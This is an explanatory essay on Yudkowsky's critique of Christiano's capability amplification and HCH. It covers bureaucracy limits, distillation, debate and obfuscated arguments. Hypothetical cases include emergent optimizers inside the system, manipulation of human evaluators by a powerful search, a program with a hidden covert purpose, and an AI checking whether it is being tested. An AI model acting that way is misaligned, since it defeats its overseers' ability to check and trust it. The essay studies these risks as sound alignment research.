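# Yudkowsky's bureaucracy critique of Christiano's capability amplification and HCH

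## What did Christiano propose, and what did Yudkowsky object to?

Capability amplification is a method for building AI systems that can do more than people can but are still "aligned", meaning that they try to do what the people they act for want. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed it in a series of blog posts. He proposed to take a weak agent that is already safe, combine many copies of it into a more capable system, and train a new agent to behave as that system does. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the plan in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He doubted that the combined system could become very capable, or that it would be aligned merely because its members were.

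### Amplify, distil, repeat

Training a machine-learning system requires some signal of how well it is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. For other tasks, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, no single person can do the work or judge the result, except perhaps by waiting years to see the outcome. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, argue that developers usually fall back on a proxy for such tasks, and that a system that optimizes hard for a proxy can go badly wrong. For example, an agent that learns to raise users' reported satisfaction may do so by manipulating them.

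Christiano wanted amplification to provide a better judge of an AI's work. A person checking the work of an agent as clever as themselves may miss its mistakes or tricks, but is more likely to catch them with the help of a staff of assistants. In a comment under Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano described the aim as "an oversight process smarter than the system we are training".

In each round of the method, a human expert, H, receives a question and writes down a smaller question whose answer would help. A copy of the current agent, X, answers it. H repeats this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question. H and the copies together make up the amplified system. In the distillation step, X trains on the recorded pairs of questions and final answers until it can produce such answers directly, without H or the smaller questions. The improved X then serves as the assistant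 in the next round. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes this as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[n] is the agent after n rounds.

At the start X answers at random, so it learns only from questions that H can answer without help. Once X can answer those, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simpler ones for X, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, compares this to taking two steps forward and one step back. Each new agent is stronger than the last but weaker than the amplified system that trained it, so the overseer should remain more capable than the agent it trains.

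Christiano and his co-authors tried the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program split the problems in place of the human. The agent learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. So the loop can work without anyone supplying the right answers, at least when a good way of splitting the problem exists and somebody knows it. Christiano and his co-authors say their experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

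### HCH, the idealised limit

Christiano used an idealisation called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", to ask what the loop could achieve at best. He defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he posted on 29 January 2016 and again in 2018. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end.

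The definition doesn't guarantee that the process ends. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tower of copies grows forever and nobody does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, described a policy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers whatever he can, splits whatever is too complicated, and consults the machine separately on each part. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research group that studied how to divide up thinking, gives an example in which each worker gets fifteen minutes. The worker at the top must find 351 × 5019. She can ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add the two replies, and neither copy needs to know what the product is for.

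Christiano called HCH an "inaccessible ideal" and used it as his most precise definition of what a person would conclude after unlimited reflection and help. He also listed variants that somebody could build. In one of them, a prediction algorithm guesses what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Such a system can never be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and Christiano suspected that this variant would be less capable.

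The trained agents are not HCH either. Each round of training uses only one level of splitting, and the finished agent answers in whatever way it has learned to. If all goes well, its answers approximate those that an enormous team of copies of H would give, without such a team ever existing.

Zhu distinguishes two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, a copy receives a question, returns an answer and is gone. In strong HCH, the copies can exchange more than one message, and they can read and write to a shared memory. In Ought's description, a worker who consults a copy gets back a reply and a reference to that copy's state, and can use the reference to send a follow-up question or pass it to someone else. By 2018 Christiano meant the strong version when he wrote "HCH", although most of his readers took it to mean the weak one. The difference matters for the dispute with Yudkowsky because the members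 of strong HCH can together carry out any computer program, including one that none of them understands.

The size of a weak HCH tree is easy to work out once it has a limit. Suppose each member consults b copies and the consulting goes d levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + b + b² + … + b^d members, which comes to

(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

With b = 10 and d = 6, this is 9,999,999/9, or 1,111,111 workers. If each works for one day, the tree contains about 3,000 years of labour, although no member has seen more than a day of it. Each further level multiplies the total by roughly ten. A commenter asked Christiano what ten levels could do (d = 9, so about 1.1 billion workers). He guessed that they could get from no knowledge of calculus to somewhere around general relativity if members could pass along references to stored material. He added that most people were less optimistic.

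The definition of HCH does not fix how long each member works. The figure of one day comes from Yudkowsky's account of his conversations with Christiano. The period is short because the agents learn by imitating recorded examples of people at work, and each example takes as much human time as the task itself. A million one-day examples would take about 2,700 years of human labour, and a million one-month examples about thirty times that. Short working lives limit the labour needed, but they also mean that no member can spend even a week learning a subject before being useful in it.

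### The notes of March 2018

That spring, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. The first item on his own list of obstacles that might defeat the plan was the possibility that some parts of thinking are too big to learn safely from a human but also impossible to decompose safely. Yudkowsky was not among the three winners, but his critique concerns the same obstacle.

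Yudkowsky wrote the critique on 16 March as a summary of his view of the plan, and MIRI (2018) published it on its blog on 19 May, basically unedited, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the plan. He complained generally that it had too many free variables. Whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano had an answer that seemed to make some other difficulty worse, and Yudkowsky could not find one consistent setting of the variables at which the whole scheme worked. Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with how Yudkowsky described them, though not with how Yudkowsky described his current beliefs. He thought most of the difficulties would trouble any other approach to alignment as well.

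In an earlier conversation, Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what the big aggregate would look like in practice, before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for a single day, pass around other workers' phone numbers, and have no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He reported that Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

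The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. By following rules for handling pieces of paper, he sends out sensible Chinese answers. Searle concluded that nothing in this arrangement understands Chinese, because neither the man nor any single step of the procedure does. Yudkowsky rejects that inference and thinks that the room as a whole can understand Chinese. But in that case the man has no influence over what the room means. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, his taste in food makes no difference to the order. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who expects a system of aligned parts to be aligned repeats Searle's mistake in reverse, by inferring that the whole has good intentions because its parts do. Both inferences need a further premise, and Yudkowsky did not know which one Christiano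 wanted to use.

### Two objections

Yudkowsky doubted that such limited members could together form a capable system. As he understood the plan, they live for a day and may be less intelligent than the average person. He was not sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever invent fire or the wheel, let alone his test case, Hessian-free optimization, which is a technique for training neural networks. Christiano replied that they really disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that the obvious way to settle this was to run experiments on simpler tasks.

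Yudkowsky's doubt about alignment would remain even if the aggregate turned out to be brilliant. He thought an agent's good intentions apply to what the agent understands. If decent people were trained to operate the parts of a computer, he argued, their decency would not pass into the program it runs. Letting them depart from the rules whenever they saw fit would not help, because they could not tell whether the program was doing good or harm. Christiano answered that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment arises specifically from processes inside a system that optimise for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and then repeat the step.

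One can accept either objection without the other, but they are harder to answer together. A bureaucracy can get around the first by having its members execute, step by step, a powerful program that none of them understands. It is then as capable as the program, but the members' good intentions have no obvious way to influence what the program does. To answer both objections, Christiano needs a bureaucracy that spreads a difficult idea over many members and still leaves them able to notice, collectively, when the idea is being misused.

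Much of the post concerns distillation instead. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. Yudkowsky thought this was the most interesting idea in the plan, because it would avoid what he calls X-and-only-X, the problem of checking that an output serves its stated purpose and no hidden one. But he also thought that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shuusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shuusaku's. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would therefore already be dangerously powerful, while a weaker one would imitate them imperfectly and might fail to preserve their goodness. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plan did not depend on it. He expected to train imperfect imitations and have smarter overseers inspect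 their reasoning.

Yudkowsky's examples are a thought experiment and a piece of mathematics, and he cites no study of organisations. Later discussion has sometimes turned his critique into a claim about human institutions, roughly that a committee cannot outthink a genius, but that slogan does not appear in his post. The institutional version grew out of later comments and posts, beginning with a reader who commented under the post that companies look like a counterexample.

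Yudkowsky also made several concessions. He wrote that the capability problem would be somewhat less severe if the members were long-lived copies of Christiano, and he believed that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things". He called Christiano "reasonably aligned" and was more or less willing to give him the keys to the universe, expecting him to hand them back. He objected instead to the version with short-lived, less capable members, which Christiano had adopted to limit costs. He admitted that he could not point to any MIRI paper that solved the problem of aligning a powerful AI either. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use, and wished the amount were larger.

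## Can many limited minds do the work of one great mind?

Christiano once challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that a system like Christiano's could not pass. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky answers by imagining workers who live for only one day. They start out knowing only concrete arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization.

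Hessian-free optimization trains a neural network by using both the slope and the curvature of its error to choose each change to the network's weights. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, describes that curvature, but it would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The method therefore computes only the Hessian-vector products it needs, without building the full table.

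Yudkowsky admitted that hardly anyone used Hessian-free optimization by 2018. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design, whereas people can think of a second derivative as acceleration. Even if a good metaphor existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

Yudkowsky added the condition that the workers must not simply operate a machine that runs a smarter program. Otherwise the challenge would be easy to meet in theory, because strong HCH can run any program by having each worker carry out a single step, as Ought notes. Yudkowsky compares such workers to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Alex Zhu, who wrote the FAQ on Christiano's agenda, called them "human transistors" in the comments. The same condition applies to Yudkowsky's example of people with an IQ of 90.

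### An outside measure of success

Christiano offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a tree search looks ahead from them and finds better ones. The network then trains to suggest the better moves directly, which gives the next search a stronger starting point. Yudkowsky agreed that this works, and said it does so because the search keeps improving as it runs longer and the rules of Go determine who has won.

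He contrasted it with an imaginary Go network that has no search. Running this network for more iterations improves its move somewhat. An engineer trains a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 iterations, runs the result for another 200, and repeats the process. But if the original network stops improving after a while, however long it runs, the engineer's procedure stalls too. Nothing in the procedure can reveal this, because it never uses the results of games. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification can succeed only if the system being amplified could already become very smart in the limit.

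Christiano accepted most of this. He agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider that a strong objection, because he expected people, even with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

Neither of them gave evidence on whether people are more like the search or the stalled network, and the answer probably depends on the problem being solved. A group working on a theorem can check a proposed proof line by line, but a group working on economic policy has only its own opinion of its progress, so it could settle on a bad answer and never find out.

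### Weeks, minutes and reading in

Zhu gave the example of uploading a human brain to a computer and running it at 10,000 times normal speed. He thought that however this problem was split up, it would still need the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist. Christiano asked whether Zhu really believed that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could not match one scientist working for a year. The group would have about 1,900 times as much labour.

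Zhu found it plausible that large teams of people working for a week each could reproduce any human intellectual progress, but he doubted that people with much less time could. He proposed replacing each one-week scientist with ten million scientists who have ten minutes each, and thought the ten million could not match the one unless they became human transistors. Together, the ten million would have about 1.67 million hours, roughly 41,700 times as much as one scientist working a forty-hour week.

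His reason was that each newcomer needs time to catch up. He cited a Slate Star Codex blog post about alchemists, who must learn what earlier generations found before they can add to it, and who have only one lifetime to do both. If a worker lives for time T and needs time r to catch up, T − r is left for new work. When r is as large as T, no time is left, and adding workers doesn't help.

Zhu guessed that a scientist with a week might need a day or two to absorb what the rest of the system had learned. If each scientist works for T = 40 hours and spends r = 16 of them catching up, 24 useful hours remain, so a relay of 84 scientists could supply a 2,000-hour working year. If r rises to 39 hours, the relay needs 2,000 scientists, and at 40 hours no number is enough. r tends to rise as a project goes on, since there is more to catch up on. Another commenter could easily imagine a scientist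 spending the whole week digesting earlier work, then vanishing and leaving the next one to do the same.

Ought tried this kind of handover with people in an experiment called relay programming. Programmers took turns working on a coding problem for ten minutes each, with only the code and notes that earlier programmers left. A programmer who needs eight minutes to understand that code has two minutes to improve it.

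Christiano answered that the knowledge can be divided as well as the work, so that nobody has to catch up on everything. He gave the example of a theory that describes reality as the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One worker can represent A and another B, while others refer to the theory without unpacking either. He claimed that anything people can formalize, including calculus, can be distributed this way. He said intuition only reaches the same conclusions faster than the formal machinery would.

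*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on language models, has since proved a version of that claim. A recursive model can set its work aside, give a smaller problem to a fresh copy of itself, and resume when the copy returns an answer. The paper shows that every computable problem can be split up in this way. If each copy can hold S symbols at a time, the copies together can solve problems whose computing time grows exponentially with S, so doubling S roughly squares the computation they can do. An ordinary model would have to hold a text whose length grows exponentially with S to do the same.

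The theorem shows that small working memories are no barrier in principle. But it doesn't rule out human transistors, because they also split a computation into steps. It also concerns problems that some program can already solve, while Yudkowsky's workers would first have to discover the method.

The commenter who imagined the week of digestion also questioned whether one worker could hand over everything the next would need. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints, a single table contains everything needed for the next step, so a stranger could take over at any point. The commenter suspected that creative science is different, because a discovery in one line of enquiry changes where it is worth looking in the others, and workers on separate branches of a tree can't easily share such hints. Christiano replied that a worker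 could have the other branch's entire computation run again as a subtask. This would be extremely wasteful, but he wasn't relying on the idealized tree to be efficient, since nobody would ever run it in full. He asked for examples of a kind of understanding in modern science that short-lived people could not divide among themselves.

### Finding an idea and checking it

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is perhaps the best example of a great mind that many limited minds might not be able to match. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu asked whether a tree of people who reason in explicit written steps could know everything that a mind like Ramanujan's knows. Christiano hoped for at least that much, because his overseer has to remain more capable than the system it trains.

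Zhu quotes a story about Ramanujan solving a puzzle. A street has houses numbered 1 to n, and the house numbers on one side of house x add up to the same total as those on the other side. The task is to find x and n, given that the street has more than 50 houses but fewer than 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When asked how he did it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to mind.

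It takes little insight to find the one solution in that range. The condition amounts to x² = n(n + 1)/2, and a few hundred workers could each test one value of n until somebody reached n = 288 and x = 204. Checking is easier still, since the houses on either side both add up to 20,706. Ramanujan's general answer is harder to reach by dividing up the work. Rearranging the condition gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1,

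which says that (2n + 1)/(2x) is very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction for that root generates the approximations 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, among others, and each of these four gives a solution. The last gives n = 288. Anyone who knows some algebra can follow this once it is written down. But no worker testing a single value of n would have a reason to think of it.

Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. Zhu concluded that explicit reasoning is good enough to verify such work, but he knew of nobody since who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and he doubted that written steps could reproduce the intuitions behind it. In this single-genius form, the objection is that a group can recognize a great idea but would not have produced it, which is a stronger objection than the claim that groups are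 stupid.

Ought tested the checking half with people, using short structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Their judgements exposed some false claims because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so even checking becomes less reliable when nobody sees the whole argument.

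In the 2018 thread, Christiano suggested that a group could imitate sudden insight by searching through a great many candidate ideas and testing each one. There are 10^300 ways to fill a hundred-word note from a vocabulary of a thousand words, which is too many to test, so the candidates would have to come from something that already tends to propose good ones. Christiano suggested drawing them from the ideas people would actually come up with. A search that powerful may also find proposals that fool the people testing them, which is part of the dispute about alignment.

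He also conceded that some skills exist only in a trained brain. If someone has practised a task for years, nobody can extract the skill through short written messages, so the group would have to learn the task from scratch. He thought that was acceptable as long as people without the training could eventually reach the same level of skill.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's plan, worried about how much computation HCH would need. Suppose that an AI proves theorems by something like Ramanujan's intuition, and HCH has to understand what it is doing. Wei Dai guessed that HCH would need to work out how the prover operates and then reproduce its reasoning. That seemed possible to him, but he saw no reason to expect it to be quick. The effort could grow much faster than the size of the computation under study. If it grew with the square, a computation of a million steps would take a trillion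 steps to understand. HCH might also have to invent new theory, such as a good way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Another commenter suggested that an overseer could reject any computation it failed to understand within a fixed multiple of the computation's own length. This would limit the effort, but the overseer might end up rejecting the Ramanujan-like AI.

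### Demonstrations and AI teams

Christiano's proposed experiments to Yudkowsky did not include the Hessian-free example, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. But he thought that people with moderate training could learn to break such a task into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors, and he was optimistic about good demonstrations within one to two years. For hard tasks he expected partial demonstrations. For instance, an ordinary person might stand in for some branches of the tree, and the group would work out a branch in full only when a sceptic challenged it.

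Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano replied that work was under way on physics questions, which he considered easier than designing Hessian-free optimization but subject to basically the same problems. He called the progress reasonable but "much slower than I had hoped". He said he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. He invited the reader to check again in a year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence against him.

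Researchers can now run such tests with language models instead of people. The models resemble Yudkowsky's workers in that each call can take in only a limited amount of text. But a modern model has already trained on a large share of the world's written mathematics, whereas his workers start with arithmetic. Testing teams of models can therefore show how much splitting up a task adds to what a given model can do, but not whether minds that know very little could invent something far beyond them.

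The clearest success is on a puzzle with a known solution method. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed them all without a mistake by giving each move to a separate agent and sampling answers until one answer led by three votes.

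Without voting, a model that makes one error in a thousand moves would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. If its samples are independent, a wrong answer gains a three-vote lead over the right one only about once in a billion moves. MAKER's samples were not fully independent, and a few moves took many more rounds than the rest.

This answers one worry about large bureaucracies, that small errors will accumulate until the result is worthless. But these agents are close to human transistors, since each makes one move and none needs a plan for the whole. Voting also has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's imaginary Go network, because it makes the most common answer more reliable even when that answer is a mistake most samples share.

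Splitting also helps with very long texts. Ought noticed that a worker with fifteen minutes can't take in a list of a million items, and proposed giving the worker a reference to open piece by piece. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) uses much the same idea. The program stores the long text outside the model, and the model writes code to inspect parts of it and calls itself on the parts that matter. The model chooses the split as it goes and can revise it after seeing the results, whereas many earlier systems followed a workflow that a person had designed.

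According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recursive version of the small model GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5, used without recursion, on difficult long-text tests, and at a lower cost per question. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that the recursive method also still performed well on inputs of a million tokens (words or parts of words) in the OOLONG test, where models that read everything in one pass did much worse. So a team of weaker minds can beat a stronger one, at least when the stronger one struggles with the amount of material. In Zhu's terms, recursion keeps r small by giving each call only the part it needs.

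On other tasks, adding agents worsens performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, across 260 configurations and six sets of tasks. The agents in a team either worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or used a mix of these arrangements. Teams did well on financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions and pool their answers. They did worse than a single agent on planning tasks where each step depends on the steps before it. A team's performance depended on whether its form of coordination suited the task.

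Coordination also takes extra work when agents build software together. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text each agent processed in teams of different sizes developing applications. The amount per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, while the team's total kept rising throughout. These figures do not show whether a larger team could build something that a smaller one could not.

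Christiano could fairly answer that neither study tests HCH. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* gave its teams and single agents comparable amounts of computing, so every message between agents used computing that a single agent could put into the task. HCH has unlimited labour and can use any amount of it on communication. That answer works for tasks where the problem is the effort coordination takes, but not for Zhu's ten-minute scientists, who had tens of thousands of times more labour than the one scientist they were meant to replace.

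## Would the good intentions of the members govern the whole?

A bureaucracy that can solve hard problems might still use that ability for something its members would oppose. Yudkowsky's argument that this could happen to Christiano's system has two premises:

1. An agent's good intentions influence only what the agent understands.
2. In the bureaucracy, no member understands what the whole is doing or why.

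These premises don't imply that the bureaucracy will do harm, only that its members' decency is no reason to expect otherwise.

The second premise is easier to question, because a group can piece together knowledge that no single member has. Suppose one member knows that a plan requires a certain chemical, and another knows that the chemical is poisonous. A third who consults both can object to the plan without knowing any chemistry. But somebody has to think to ask, and this gets harder when the danger involves an idea that nobody in the group has a word for.

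One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* suggested that aligned members guarantee only that nobody tries to sabotage the system, for instance by looking for the worst possible answer. Everything else would depend on how carefully the designer had worked out what members should do. The commenter who had imagined scientists spending their whole week catching up thought this only moved the problem, because somebody must still decide how to combine many small computations into a big one, and that seemed just as hard as ordinary alignment.

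### Where a harmful optimizer could come from

Christiano proposed keeping harmful optimization pressures out of the system, whether or not anyone understands all of it. One commenter accused him of "willful blindness" for claiming to have removed such pressures, and pointed out that even ordinary people who work for others pursue their own interests. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove the pressures but had not claimed to have done so. He also thought people were a poor comparison, because their whole evolutionary history pushes them towards their own ends. He had already conceded to Yudkowsky that aligned members can carry out unaligned optimization, and that the plan would then be "back to square one".

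He named three pressures that worried him:

- Members may deliberately run a powerful search because they need its results to stay competitive, and may be unable to align it.
- Some messages or habits may spread through the group because they are good at spreading.
- A member may sometimes begin to pursue a harmful goal, either at random or in unusual situations.

Yudkowsky's example of a harmful search was a very large bureaucracy of people with an IQ of 90 running a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps those that score best and varies them. If the score is the members' approval, the algorithm favours whatever wins it. Yudkowsky expected a process much smarter than the members to find ways of manipulating them, even if each member scored every candidate honestly.

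Christiano answered that the group evaluating the proposals can be far larger than the search that finds them. He thought the main question was whether such a group can evaluate proposals securely when each member sees only a tiny part of one. Showing members less makes them harder to manipulate, but they also understand less of what they are approving, which makes Yudkowsky's second premise more plausible.

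Members might also introduce an emergent optimizer by adopting a theory. The theory could be a set of calculations that they use because it predicts well, although nobody can interpret its internal structure. These calculations could contain a process that has its own goal and predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve that goal.

Another commenter worried about corruption. A high-level assistant commands all the assistants below it, and if it cares even slightly about its own happiness, it might trade favours with others.

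### Messages that are good at being passed on

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave an example of memetic selection that requires no bad intentions. Far down an HCH tree, one member ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. The member above is convinced and passes the message on. In a very large tree, many such messages compete for attention, and the ones that reach the top are those members most want to repeat.

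Selection can be strong even when such messages are rare. In the earlier tree, each member consults ten others, and there are six levels below the top. Suppose 100 of the million members at the bottom each write a stray message. Five members in turn must pass a message on before it reaches the top. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting there. But if one of the 100 messages is so persuasive that each member has a 90% chance of passing it on, its chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The person at the top is then about 600 times as likely to see that message as to see at least one of the other 99.

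This calculation treats the five decisions as independent. But in HCH all five members are copies of the same person, so an argument that exploits a weakness in one will probably work on the others.

True messages can also be persuasive, and members can ask fresh copies to check a claim before they repeat it. Wentworth doubted that checking would be enough. He argued that well-meaning people still tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more likely to spread. When someone proposed devoting 90% or even 99% of the labour to supervision and better incentives, he replied that designing these seemed about as hard as alignment itself. Another reader suggested attaching HCH to a laboratory, where experiments could test many of the smaller questions. This would help much more with claims about chemistry than with claims about what the person at the top ought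 to want.

### Can the members find a harmful thought?

Christiano's main defence against emergent optimizers is that they must at some point think about how to subvert the system. If members can split up the task of understanding that thinking, they can check whether any part of a theory is doing something harmful.

The inspection may itself need searches, which could produce more optimizers to inspect. Christiano argued that this regress ends, because inspectors can understand an optimizer using only the kinds of search that it runs internally to make sense of the world, and these are easier than the search that produced it. Each inspection therefore relies on easier searches than the one before, until the searches are simple enough to trust.

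In a later exchange, Yudkowsky objected that the inspection assumes a solution to the whole problem. He argued that anyone who can examine single steps of thought for properties that add up to an intelligent and aligned whole could use the same knowledge to build an aligned AI directly. He also doubted that people can read the important steps. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks part of general intelligence. An inspector would therefore have to judge a step such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", and it is not obvious how a person would do that.

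Christiano agreed that any safe method of amplification could probably also yield a safe AI without amplification, and called that a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. But he thought the directly built AI might be extremely inefficient, because someone could know which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective. On unreadable steps, he hoped that if an AI had learned how to cause a catastrophe, explaining how would not be much harder than causing it. He admitted that getting such an explanation out of a complex model involved several hard steps.

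### Obfuscated arguments

Christiano's later research made that hope look weaker. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported on experiments with debate, a related method in which two debaters defend different answers before a less expert judge. The debaters break their arguments into smaller claims and argue about one at a time until the judge can decide. When people debated physics problems this way, the researchers found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

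One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that the number is composite, so one of the two claims must be false, but can't say which without knowing where the factors lie.

The trick also works in logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each claim in the same way, and there is still only one false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

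An honest argument can be as long as a dishonest one and depend on as many steps. The judge hears one debater insist an error is unlikely and the other insist there is one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to search it for a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

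They expected the same difficulty in amplification, where a tree could produce a harmful answer even though nearly every step is sound. Christiano's defence doesn't fail completely, because an optimizer planning harm has the relevant knowledge somewhere, whereas nobody knows where the flaw in an obfuscated argument is. But the members also rely on a large argument to conclude that a process is harmless. If the process relies on learned intuitions, turning them into steps that a person can check may produce an argument too long for anyone to search.

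Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She earns points if she is right about the direction and loses them if she is wrong.

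In the RSA example, Bob can put the first claim at 50%, and the second at 0% if the first is true, without finding the factors. Alice can't find them either, so her guesses about his errors are no better than chance and she earns roughly nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can find suitable estimates with not much more computation than Alice uses.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Many correct arguments fail this test. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, all correct and necessary. Bob can call each step 99.9% likely, given the ones before it, and be almost exactly right every time, but his estimates give the whole proof a probability of only 37%. The protocol protects against false arguments partly by rejecting correct ones like this. Alice can make an argument stable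 by collecting many independent pieces of evidence, but safety then depends on that independence, which the protocol doesn't check.

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that it did not solve the examples in her original post and should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Another reader asked what would happen if human judges had a systematic bias. Irving replied that there are two separate questions: whether the full computation, with every branch worked out, would be safe despite human errors, and whether training by debate would reproduce that computation. The protocol mostly helps with the second. Yudkowsky's argument about the bureaucracy concerns the first.

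Early results from training are poor. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the protocol or settled into uninformative play, and did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way such models learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. But before training, their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about much more capable models.

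### Hidden purposes and imitation

Members may also have to judge a finished product without seeing the thinking behind it. Yudkowsky's example of X-and-only-X, the problem of getting a system to do X and nothing else, is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can run it, confirm that it works and count the moves. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, and a test of cube-solving would not reveal this. A careful team has to rule out every hidden purpose, work that a careless team can skip when it trains an AI on the test. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind could easily add two years to a project.

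Christiano described the problem slightly differently, saying that training on the test selects only for solving cubes but may produce an AI with a purpose of its own. The AI's programs would then both solve cubes and serve that purpose.

An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would hide a transmitter in the program only if the programmer would have done so. If the imitation is inexact, the risk depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was certain to differ from him only in having an IQ five points lower. But an imitation that merely seems human to a human observer could hide anything the observer can't detect.

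Christiano did not rely on exact imitation, but he needed his smarter overseers to be able to tell from an AI's internal reasoning whether an action had a harmful side effect. He also needed ways to find the rare situations in which the AI would behave badly. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". His imitations could make plenty of mistakes, as long as none came from a process aiming at harm.

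In the later exchange, a sceptic worried about an AI that spends 99% of its thinking on being helpful and 1% on working out whether anyone is testing it. Christiano hoped that an adversary with access to the same internal computations could use that 1% to find the situations in which the AI would misbehave.

Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" to imitate people well enough to preserve their intelligence and goodness, especially inside a strange bureaucracy. After GPT-3, Christiano argued that language models had made this view look much worse than it did in 2018. He said the models imitated people inexactly and were far from superintelligent, but they did useful work, and their answers about what one ought to do broadly matched people's. He thought they would probably keep these qualities when many of them worked together, though he called that unclear.

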